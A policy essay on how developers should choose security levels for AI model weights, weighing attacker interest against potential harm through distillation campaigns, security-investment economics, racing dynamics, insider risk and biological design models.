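Distillation provides the best-documented evidence of demand. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His memo mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

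In their warning that September, three US agencies named the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these firms had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

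Two days after the warning, Anthropic published its own figures, attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, or about 850 per account each day.

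If these attributions are right, some AI companies will go to great lengths, and break their suppliers' rules, to get frontier models' capabilities. But a company that gets much of the benefit through fraudulent accounts has less reason to steal the weights, so the campaigns suggest that both *V* and *S* are high. If developers block distillation, *S* will fall and the weights will become more attractive to the same companies. Distillation may also reduce other attackers' interest, because Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, which makes some of what they extract free to everyone.

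The known thefts from AI companies have involved know-how. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that an intruder had taken details of OpenAI's technology from employees' online discussions the year before, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. These cases show that people will steal from AI companies, but the thieves may have wanted something else more and taken know-how because it is much easier to carry away than terabytes of weights.

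Official threat assessments and intrusions on other targets are mostly evidence of what attackers can do. RAND cites the US government's annual threat assessment, which judged that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China has strong incentives to steal unreleased models. To show that Chinese hackers are also able to, the article cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-related activity rose 150% in 2024, along with breaches at Microsoft, the State Department and telephone companies.

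In December 2026 US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several government agencies with an AI-powered tool called Artex, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers reportedly got into sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Attackers this skilled could probably threaten an AI company too. However, their targets show that they are interested in government secrets, and the tool shows that they have a use for AI in hacking and already have some way to get it.

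Experts nevertheless take state theft seriously. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). But Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security. A company that was sure a foreign state wanted its weights would presumably spend more, unless it thought no affordable defence would work.

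### The case for setting the level by interest

How well a security level protects the weights depends on which attackers it can stop. If an intelligence service wants a model enough to mount an OC4 operation, SL3 will probably fail, and the money the developer spent moving from SL2 to SL3 will have bought little protection against that service. A developer can work out what level it needs if it knows who wants the weights and how badly, but not from a hazard estimate alone.

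Attacker interest matters most at the highest security levels. Amateurs and opportunists mostly attack whatever they can reach, so every closed model needs basic protection. States reserve their best people and most secret tools for the targets they value most, partly because each use risks revealing them. The danger of an OC5 operation is therefore concentrated on very few models. A developer that protected every hazardous model at SL5 could spend most of the money on models that no OC5 operation would ever threaten.

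Attacker interest can also expose a mistake in the hazard rating. Tests miss some abilities, and developers mostly test for harms they have already thought of. A test of biological or hacking ability wouldn't show how much a model could help an agency watch millions of citizens. If such an agency tried hard to get a particular model, it would probably have a use in mind, and the developer should look again at what the model can do. If a company tried as hard, that would be weaker evidence of hazard, because the company might only want to make money.

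A developer can judge how much a foreign intelligence agency would want a model even if no attack has come to light. It can ask what the agency would do with the model, whether the agency has the computers to run it, and what else the agency could use instead. For an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, the answers suggest strong interest.

### Objections to setting the level by interest

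Estimating interest from the outside in this way starts from what the model can do, so it depends on the same imperfect tests as a hazard rating. If the tests miss an ability, the developer will probably underestimate the interest as well. Direct evidence would avoid this problem, but it is scarce. Developers can count suspicious accounts, as Anthropic did with the ones it linked to Alibaba, but an agency can plan to steal weights without first sending millions of requests. Governments know more, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends that they share classified threat intelligence with developers, although outsiders would then be unable to check the basis for a security level.

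Attackers' interest can also change faster than defences. It may drop when a developer starts selling access to a previously unreleased model, and again when an open-weight model matches it. It may rise sharply if someone discovers that the model can break encryption. Some SL4 measures take years to put in place, so a developer can't adjust its security to each change and has to plan for the highest level of interest it expects.

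Attackers' capabilities are changing too. In September 2026 Anthropic said that lone operators could now use AI to run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). If so, people who wanted the weights but couldn't steal them, such as activists who would publish them, become a threat. Banerjee considers this possibility and isn't concerned, because states would still be more dangerous. That is reasonable for a model with defences against states, but less reassuring for one at SL2 if its developer was relying on everyone who wanted the weights lacking the skill to steal them.

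Many of the people who describe the threat also gain from it. Constantin quotes the head of Strider, a security company, as saying that Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries. Three of the twelve contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the agenda discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. American developers may benefit when Washington treats their Chinese competitors as thieves, and one of them, Anthropic, took its figures for Alibaba from its own records. RAND did ask independent reviewers to look for signs of bias, and Meserole, whose organisation represents developers, conceded that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate".

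Developers also have a motive to play the threat down. If a company admitted that several states were after its weights, it would invite demands for expensive security, and its customers and investors might worry. We therefore can't infer from self-interest alone whether the public estimates are too high or too low. Claims that include dates, accounts and company names deserve more weight than general statements about targeting, because the accused can at least dispute them.

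Even a perfect measure of attackers' interest would not show whether the public has a stake in the theft. The public has hardly any stake in the theft of the trading firm's model, but governments may claim one when the thief is a foreign state. Kratsios wrote in his memo that the distillation campaigns were "exploiting American expertise and innovation", which is mainly a complaint about lost advantage. Losing a lead could do serious harm if the other country used the model for surveillance or weapons. If its companies only sold cheaper chatbots, American developers would lose money but their customers might gain. A government that bases a security requirement on foreign interest still has to explain what the foreign state would do with the weights.

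## Valuable models with little capacity for harm

Attackers may badly want a model even if nobody could do much harm with it. One example is the trading firm's price forecaster, which the table compares with three others. The levels are rough judgements based on RAND's classes of attack operation.

| Model | Likely thieves | Level if interest decides | Level if harm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price forecaster | Competitors, disgruntled employees | SL3 | SL1 |
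| Profitable chatbot below every capability threshold | Extortionists, employees with a buyer | SL3 | SL1 |
| Video generator | Competitors, employees with a buyer | SL3 | SL1, or more if faked images count as harm |
| Unreleased model that speeds up AI research | States | SL4 or SL5 | SL1, unless faster research counts as harm |

The chatbot is an ordinary commercial product that makes money because it is cheap and reliable. Its developer's tests place it below every capability threshold, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A state could rent the chatbot or download a similar model instead of stealing the weights, but a criminal group might steal them to extort the developer.

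A video generator can't help anyone make a pathogen or break into a network, so it also falls below the usual thresholds. But a thief could remove the filters that stop customers from making sexual images of real people or fake footage of a politician. If the developer counts those harms, the security level the model needs depends on how much better it is than the video generators anyone can download. The price forecaster has no such harmful use, so it is a clearer example of a valuable model with little capacity for harm.

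The unreleased model is valuable mainly because it saves time. Suppose the thief would otherwise wait *D* months for a model as good, and the stolen one makes the thief's researchers *m* times as fast. The thief gains about (*m* − 1)*D* months of research, if it has enough computing power. If the wait is six months, a model that makes research 20% faster gains the thief about five weeks, and the fivefold speed-up in Banerjee's example gains it two years.

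A state might use one of its best operations to gain two years, but probably not to gain five weeks. Tests for biological and hacking ability might show little danger in either model. But OpenAI's policy also covers AI that improves itself, and a fivefold speed-up would presumably cross that threshold. So if the developer tests for more than weapons and hacking, the research model that states want most is also the one most likely to count as dangerous.

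### Whose loss counts

If a competitor steals a trading firm's price forecaster, only the firm loses much. Companies might invest less in models they couldn't keep to themselves, which would eventually harm the public somewhat, but the firm suffers the first loss and can decide how much to spend on preventing it.

An owner already has reason to protect its own revenue, so on this argument a government needs to require security only where a theft would harm others. Economists call such harm an externality. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* gives the example of a company that gets hacked without the public ever finding out. Users and national security may suffer, while the company loses neither money nor reputation.

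In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) weigh the case for leaving security to the market. Frontier developers have money, expertise and valuable intellectual property, and several have published security commitments. But they are competing with one another, and a company may see security as a delay that its competitors aren't accepting. Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives are enough, particularly against states. The public bears much of the risk when a company neglects security for a dangerous model, whereas shareholders would bear nearly all the risk for the price forecaster, and they can replace the managers.

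Some models that show no dangerous abilities in testing could still harm outsiders if stolen. Brundage lists models trained on very sensitive data among those that may be worth protecting. A hospital's diagnostic model, for instance, might reveal information about the patients whose records it was trained on. That risk would justify a public requirement, but a privacy rule would fit it better than a security level meant for weapons and hacking.

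The externality argument applies only to what a government should require. A developer can legitimately choose SL3 for its chatbot purely to protect its income. Confusion arises when the company presents this as a public safety measure, or when a regulator takes a high security level as a sign that the model is dangerous.

### What an owner would spend on its own account

The standard model of how much a firm should spend on protecting information comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It has these terms:

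- *λ* is the money the firm loses if a breach occurs.
- *t* is the probability that somebody attacks.
- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- *L* = *tλ*, so the expected loss without further spending is *vL*.
- *z* is the extra spending, which lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*).

The firm's net benefit is [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*. Each further dollar buys less protection than the last, so the firm should stop spending when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

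To get numerical results, Gordon and Loeb tried two classes of breach function, *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), where *α* and *β* measure how well security spending works. In both classes, the best amount to spend is below *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss *vL*. The expected loss can be far smaller than the value of the model.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a later version that adds other people's losses to the firm's own. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model falls in the first class, with *β* = 1 and *α* = 0.04 per million dollars, and its owner expects to lose $100 million if it spends nothing more on security. The owner's best choice is to spend another $25 million, which halves an attacker's chance of success. If outsiders would also lose an expected $300 million, the best amount for everyone together is $75 million, which cuts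 the attacker's chance to a quarter of its original level. A public requirement would have to make up the $50 million difference. Theft of the price forecaster would cost outsiders almost nothing, so the two amounts would be nearly the same.

Mathematicians have since extended the 37% figure to many other breach functions, but it does not hold for all of them. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that meet all the original assumptions and call for spending close to 50%. When he relaxed one technical condition, the share could approach 100%. Nobody knows which function describes the protection of model weights, so 37% is not a reliable budget rule for a developer.

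Gordon and Loeb also show that a company should not always spend more to protect more vulnerable information, because some information is too exposed to be worth defending. In a numerical example from the second class, extra security is worth its cost only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. If a top intelligence service could almost certainly beat a company's defences, the company may do best to spend nothing more against that service and concentrate on preventing theft by criminals and its own staff. This decision is sensible for the chatbot, but for a dangerous model it would suit the company while leaving the public exposed.

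Gordon and Loeb's model covers only a single period, a single threat and a risk-neutral firm. It assumes that even a small sum buys some protection, but a developer moving to SL4 must buy much of the special hardware before it gets any benefit. Gordon and Loeb also say they did not intend the model for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses.

It also treats the probability of an attack as fixed. Willemson points out that security spending can raise the attacker's costs, an effect the model leaves out. Attackers who choose their targets will pick another if a theft becomes too expensive, and will try harder if the weights become more valuable. So the model suits a trading firm worried about a disgruntled employee much better than a developer whose weights several states want.

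### A national lead as a public loss

Many people who write about weight security think a theft could harm the state as well as the model's owner and the public. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that a rival could match a country's enormous investment by stealing a single file, and that American companies with poor security are in effect building artificial general intelligence for the Chinese Communist Party. It gives preventing AI catastrophes as a further reason to secure the weights. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) similarly describes advanced AI as the technology that will decide global power over the next century.

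On this view, the loss of a lead is an externality. A company considers the customers it would lose but not its country's weaker position, so it spends too little on security. The unreleased research model would then need SL4 or SL5 even if no test found dangerous abilities.

Some evidence suggests that a lead in AI development is fragile. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act out a race between companies and states. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games, and it often surprised players late in the game and threatened to undo everything they had achieved. The games show what informed players think of trying, but not how often real states would succeed.

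If losing a lead would hurt people through a rival state's weapons or surveillance, that harm belongs in the hazard estimate. A theft could also do harm by taking away the time that a secure lead gives a developer to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. In a simplified race, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development over safe development. This doesn't settle what a theft would do, because a thief that catches up is no longer behind and may take fewer risks, while the former leader now has a close competitor. Participants also responded to what their opponents had just done, so one reckless competitor could make the other reckless too.

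Even if a lost lead counts as a public harm, a rule based on it would cover nearly every frontier model, because most new ones put their developer's country ahead in something, if only for a few months. The rule would require the highest security level even for a model whose only advance is slightly better help with writing emails, and it would not distinguish among the models a developer most needs to rank. A government could narrow the rule to leads that matter for military power or the speed of research, and to cases where the rival has the computers to use the weights. The narrower rule would exclude the chatbot but still cover the unreleased research model.

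The answer also differs by country. Every government would count an epidemic as a harm, but when the United States loses its lead to China, Brazil may not care. Some governments might prefer two leading countries to one. A national security agency can reasonably act in its own country's interest, but that interest isn't a reasonable basis for an international standard, or for the security levels of a developer that says they protect humanity.

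A state that wants to keep a lead can help pay for the security this requires. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, SL5 could take five years of research and development and a massive investment, which few companies would make for the sake of their country's position. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Brundage makes a similar case for shared research into hardware and software that would make weights harder to copy, since what one company learns can lower the cost for all. Public funding also avoids a problem with regulation in this case, which would make the owner of a harmless model pay for a benefit to the state.

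### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Protecting a lead could also make AI development less safe. *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a short forum post, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first to build artificial general intelligence could dominate everybody else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. Each improvement in security therefore makes being first more valuable, and may lead developers to hurry and neglect safety.

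This objection matters most for models with little capacity for misuse. Jordan concedes that he ignored misuse and that considering it makes the case for security much stronger. If novices could use a model to make a pathogen, keeping it from them plainly matters more than a possible effect on the pace of research. The unreleased research model is a harder case, because security would protect the same lead that encourages racing.

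People disagree about whether slower investment would be good. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Ball sees as a drawback much the same effect that Jordan hopes for. Truth on the Market disputes Ball's claim and says he misunderstands how markets create value.

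A formal version of the racing argument can be built from a model in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In it, *N* companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. But a company accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the cumulative risk by at least

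*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. With Gan's figures for three companies the threshold is about 8.3% a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of it. Companies that decided jointly would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25%.

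Gan finds that if every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. The period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Halving *κ* would only extend the period to 29 months and lower the probability to 49%. The 75% is an assumption from a worked scenario. With a starting probability of 25%, slowing down removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

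Theft differs from publication in ways that weaken the analogy. Publication reaches every company at once, and they all expect it. A thief takes the weights secretly, perhaps months late, and shares them with nobody. A developer that doesn't expect a theft won't slow down because of one. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who are the thieves that matter here.

Theft could even speed up the race in Gan's model, because it may bring in a competitor that couldn't otherwise have taken part. The model's probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four. Weak security might therefore lower *κ*, which slows all the companies down, or raise *N*, the number of companies, which speeds them up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

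Jordan himself noticed a problem with the objection. If theft made the prize worthless, investors should have stayed away, yet he wrote just after OpenAI had raised $40 billion. Banerjee's doubts about selling access to stolen models suggest an explanation. A state that steals the weights can use them but can hardly take the developer's customers, so investors keep most of their returns. If so, better security would add little to the commercial incentive to race, though it might still add to the incentive for governments, which care more about who else has the model.

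The racing objection is therefore a reason to be cautious about assuming that every national lead is worth protecting, but a poor reason to leave weights exposed. A government that fears a race can slow it directly. In Gan's model, a common limit on research slows every company without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

### How long a valuable model stays harmless

General models that are profitable but below every threshold may exist only temporarily. Developers make general models more useful by improving their reasoning, programming and knowledge of science, and the same improvements help with hacking and biology. Mitch and colleagues note that the models that led to heightened safeguards in 2025 included a Claude model that might help with biological weapons and a Gemini model that was approaching a threshold for damaging cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google had built these models for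 ordinary customers. A general model that is still well below every threshold is probably small or old.

A thief can also train a stolen model further, which might make a harmless chatbot dangerous. But the thief could do the same to an open-weight model without stealing anything, so further training makes the theft more dangerous only if the stolen weights are a better starting point than the ones anyone can download.

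If a chatbot is no better than the free open-weight models, thieves who want to use it, rather than extort its developer, have no reason to steal it. If it is well ahead of those models, it is a frontier model and may well be dangerous. Few general models are therefore both harmless and worth stealing to use. One might be a model that is no more capable than the free ones but much cheaper to run. Competitors would want it, and stealing it would lower criminals' costs without giving them new abilities.

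Specialised models are better counterexamples. A price forecaster trained only on market data contains no knowledge of software or biology for a thief to extract, and turning it into a hacking tool would require training it almost from scratch. Improving its forecasts won't make it more useful for hacking. It can also stay valuable for years, because the firm that owns it doesn't sell access and open-weight developers have no particular reason to imitate it. A video generator is a weaker counterexample, because each improvement also makes its fakes more convincing.

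A model with a narrow purpose can still be capable of harm. One that designs proteins, for example, might help somebody design a toxin. A company may also build its specialised model by giving a general one extra training. The trading firm could adapt a large language model to read company reports and predict prices. If it started from an open-weight model, a thief would gain only the forecasting skill. If it started from a closed frontier model licensed from the developer, the stolen model could do most of what the frontier model can, so the firm would need to protect it at the level the original requires.

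## Dangerous models that capable attackers have little reason to steal

Most thieves would have little use for a protein-design model from a university laboratory. It can't write software or plan a hacking campaign, a state with good biologists could probably train its own, and a criminal would struggle to find a buyer. But it might give real help to someone who wanted to make a toxin or a virus more dangerous. For such a model, a security level based on the harm a stolen copy could do would be higher than one based on how much capable attackers want to steal it.

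| Model | Who might want the weights | Level if interest decides | Level if harm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small biological design model in a university | Other laboratories, a few would-be misusers | SL1 or SL2 | SL3 or higher |
| Older general model that still helps with weapons | Would-be misusers | SL2 | SL3 or higher |
| Small research model trained without safeguards | Would-be misusers | SL2 | SL3 or higher |

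These levels are rough judgements. The last column is open-ended because a developer that goes by harm alone doesn't know which thieves to expect.

The older general model is a company's retired flagship. States have little use for it, because free open-weight models now program and reason better. Its theft would add little danger unless those newer models are worse at helping with weapons, which could happen if their developers filtered dangerous biology out of the training data.

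Some models without safeguards are research versions that developers use to test for dangerous abilities. If such a version is as capable as the company's newest product, spies will want it just as much, and it needs at least the same security level. The table therefore refers to a smaller model, such as one researchers trained on dangerous material to study safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's argument for level 2+

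The clearest published reasoning about this kind of case comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose version 3.1 appeared in April. One of its thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving low- to medium-resourced actors enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. For such a model DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+", and its reasons can be set out as an argument:

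1. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so the theft, alteration or leak of the weights could be highly damaging.
2. The actors who would probably gain most from the model have low to medium resources.
3. Those actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3 groups.
4. Therefore level 2+ is the minimum appropriate level.

On this argument, even a very hazardous model can have a lower security level if the people who would use its weights to do harm could not steal them. This is better than setting the level by the hazard alone.

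Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. DeepMind's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and a round-the-clock response team. Earlier versions of the framework recommended plain SL2 for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. If the misusers were the only people who might steal the weights, plain SL2 would probably still be enough. The extra measures suggest that DeepMind doesn't entirely rely on its own assumption that the thieves would be the misusers.

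### Whether the people who gain most are weak

DeepMind's argument depends heavily on what "low to medium resourced" means. Zhang complains that developers often leave their assumptions about misusers implicit or poorly grounded, and DeepMind gives no budget or headcount alongside its recommendation. RAND's OC3 class explicitly includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, which might both want a biological weapon and be able to attempt the theft. DeepMind's argument excludes them only if they count as too well resourced to be among the main beneficiaries.

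It might benefit a good deal, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews how AI's help differs between users. Lone actors get information and troubleshooting, but still lack laboratory skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, which lets them turn information into practical ability. States probably gain less relative to what they can already do, though a small improvement may matter more in their hands.

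The user whose chance of success grows by the largest factor may not add the most to the expected harm. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and an organised group's from 20% to 30% (invented figures). The novice's chance grows tenfold but rises by only 0.9 percentage points, while the group's rises by ten. Novices could still account for more of the total harm if there were enough of them.

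Experiments give some reason to doubt that complete novices gain the most from models. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Access to language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve completion, though participants with access got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. But in a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers argue that laboratory trials understate the risk because practical know-how is less of a barrier than people assume. The models in the laboratory trial are also now old.

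Chan and colleagues also suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Such people needn't be rich or good at hacking, which fits DeepMind's argument fairly well, though some of them work in laboratories that hold dangerous models.

### Why weak misusers don't settle the level

Even if every likely misuser were too weak to steal the weights, a lower level would follow only if misusers had no other way to get them. Roughly, the expected harm from theft is

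*H* = Σ *pᵢ* *qᵢⱼ* *hⱼ*

summed over every possible thief *i* and every possible user *j*. Here *pᵢ* is the chance that the thief gets the weights, *qᵢⱼ* is the chance that they then reach the user, and *hⱼ* is the harm that user would be expected to do with them. When the thief and the user are the same, *q* is 1. DeepMind's argument gives a reason to think that *p* is small for the users with the largest *h*. It gives no estimate of *q* for anyone else.

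As an invented example, suppose would-be misusers have a 0.1% chance a year of stealing a model at SL2 themselves. A criminal group has a 5% chance, and if it succeeds, the misusers have a one-in-five chance of getting a copy. The misusers then have a 1% chance of getting the weights through the criminals, ten times their chance of stealing them directly. If SL3 cut the criminals' chance of success to 1%, the indirect risk would fall to 0.2%. A developer could therefore need SL3 to keep a model from people who are very unlikely to beat SL2 themselves.

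Onward leakage is the spread of stolen weights from the first thief to others. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for current models because criminals could steal the weights and then publish them or let them spread widely. It adds that real assurance would take SL5.

An extortionist may publish stolen weights, a thief who sells them can't control what the buyer does with them, and even a state that keeps them secret can lose them to another thief. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

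The known leaks of leading models also involved people who had been given the weights. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers before the weights appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for the leak of his company's model. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, and both show how easily weights escape once several organisations hold copies, although a spy agency would presumably be more careful with its copy than a researcher would.

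If no capable attacker wants a model, none will steal it and pass it on. This reply to the concern about onward leakage is fairly strong for the university's protein designer but weak for a general model, because a rival company or a state may want the weights for something unrelated to weapons. Either would acquire the weapons knowledge along with everything else in the weights.

This is a problem for DeepMind's framework, which covers frontier models, most of them general-purpose. Assuming that the thieves will be people who want to misuse the model for weapons makes most sense when the model does little besides biology. If the model also writes excellent code, that assumption leaves out most of the people who would try to steal it. DeepMind says that its actual security may commonly exceed its recommended minimum, and it has commercial reasons to protect such a model. But the public's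 safety then depends on those other reasons, because the weapons argument alone doesn't justify enough security.

Even a narrow model can be stolen by accident. An extortionist who copies everything on a university's file server may take a biological model without knowing what it is, then publish the whole collection when the university won't pay. SL2 should stop most such opportunists, which is a good reason not to settle for SL1 just because a model is obscure.

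### Insiders who need little skill

An employee who already has permission to use the weights may need no hacking skill to take them, so someone with few resources can sometimes threaten even a well-protected model. RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3 because of this access, so SL2 doesn't cover them.

Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct biological risk because they can get around the identity checks, permissions and monitoring that stop outsiders. An insider who works with a research model that never refuses may not have to steal anything, because they can ask it questions at work.

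DeepMind judges that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now to deal with the risk that insiders will misuse a model that reaches its misuse thresholds. Its framework includes no evidence for this judgement, though a company would have good reason not to publish details of its insider controls. Background checks work better against people with a suspicious past than against those who develop a grievance after joining.

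An insider with no wish to cause an epidemic might still copy the weights for money, out of anger at an employer, or from a belief that science should be open, and somebody else could later use them to do harm. Insiders are therefore a greater risk than the very small number who want to cause an epidemic would suggest.

SL3 restricts access because the chance of theft rises sharply with the number of people who can copy the weights. To use invented figures again, if 500 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of copying the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 5%. With 20 such people, it would be 0.2%.

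A developer can restrict access without adopting the rest of SL3. RAND notes that the defences against insiders and outside criminals only partly overlap, and that it grouped these attackers together because stopping them takes a similar investment. DeepMind's level 2+ adopts some of these defences without the rest, but perhaps doesn't restrict access enough. DeepMind's description of level 3 includes measures to prevent anyone from getting access unilaterally, while its examples for 2+ do not. If 2+ omits them, one determined employee might still be able to take the weights of a model that could contribute to mass deaths.

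### Hired help and AI help

A group that can't break into a laboratory might pay somebody who can. The hired thief wouldn't need to know why the customer wanted the weights, and might assume the customer was a rival company. But many people couldn't afford this, since a serious OC3 operation can cost $1 million. A terrorist who approaches criminals also risks meeting an informer. Hiring a thief is therefore plausible for a group with money but unlikely for a lone misuser. No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so there are no known cases of hired theft to learn from.

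AI may change this more than money does. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker or small group with limited technical ability used AI to compromise more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. Amazon, which investigated the campaign, found no link to any group with state resources. Its security chief said AI was letting less sophisticated people carry out certain attacks, and do so on a larger scale.

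The same campaign also supports DeepMind's side. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that when the attacker met well-defended systems, it moved on to easier ones. Amazon said the attacker's advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". The attacker even left its AI-generated plans and its victims' details on a publicly accessible server. Such an attacker would probably fail against a company that had implemented SL2 competently, and might never try very hard.

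That is somewhat reassuring for Google but less so for a university, which may well be one of the easier targets. The evidence is also ageing, because it predates Anthropic's September warning about lone operators and open-weight models have improved a good deal since February. A developer that relies on misusers being unable to break in should repeat the assessment whenever a much better hacking model becomes widely available, even if its own model hasn't changed.

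In the biological experiments, AI helped novices more on a computer than at a laboratory bench, and most of the work of stealing weights from outside happens on a computer. AI might therefore enable a weak group to steal a dangerous model before the group could use that model to build a weapon. The difficulty of laboratory work would limit the harm for a while, but the group would keep its copy and could use it as its skills and tools improved.

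However, if a group's AI is good enough to break into a laboratory, it may already give the group much of the help it wanted from a stolen model. That would weaken the case for spending heavily to protect an older general model. This argument applies less to a specialised design tool, whose abilities a general model may lack.

### Biological models outside the large companies

Most people who hold specialised biological models work in universities. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024, and finds that universities built the vast majority of those with public documentation. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Among models other than frontier language models, 1.4% had a documented safeguard, such as restricted access or the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data.

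These figures don't measure how well a laboratory guards its computers, and no public survey appears to do so. A laboratory could lack every safeguard on Epoch AI's list and still keep its servers secure. Epoch AI also has little information about models that biotech and drug companies build for themselves. Those companies have commercial reasons to protect their work, so their models may be much safer from theft than university models, but outsiders can't check.

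Many developers have already made their weights public, so attackers have no need to steal them. Epoch AI found that about 23% of the models had open weights. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier index that examined 57 leading biological tools in detail and found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues put the share of leading tools with high potential for misuse at 23%, so the 61.5% figure comes from about 13 tools, of which eight were open. The sample is small, but the index also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, so developers evidently weren't holding back the dangerous ones.

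Securing the weights may not be enough to keep attackers from getting the capabilities of a model that its developer has held back. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can produce an equivalent model. Epoch AI found that 46% of the models it surveyed had open training data and 28% had open training code. Most of them are also small, which keeps retraining costs down. A laboratory that guards its weights but publishes its training code and data gains little, unless retraining is too expensive for the people it is worried about.

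Small models also lack one of the main protections against theft, which is the size of the weights file. Most of Epoch AI's models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a frontier model but would hardly delay the theft of a two-gigabyte file, so a small model needs tighter control over who can access it than a frontier model at the same nominal security level.

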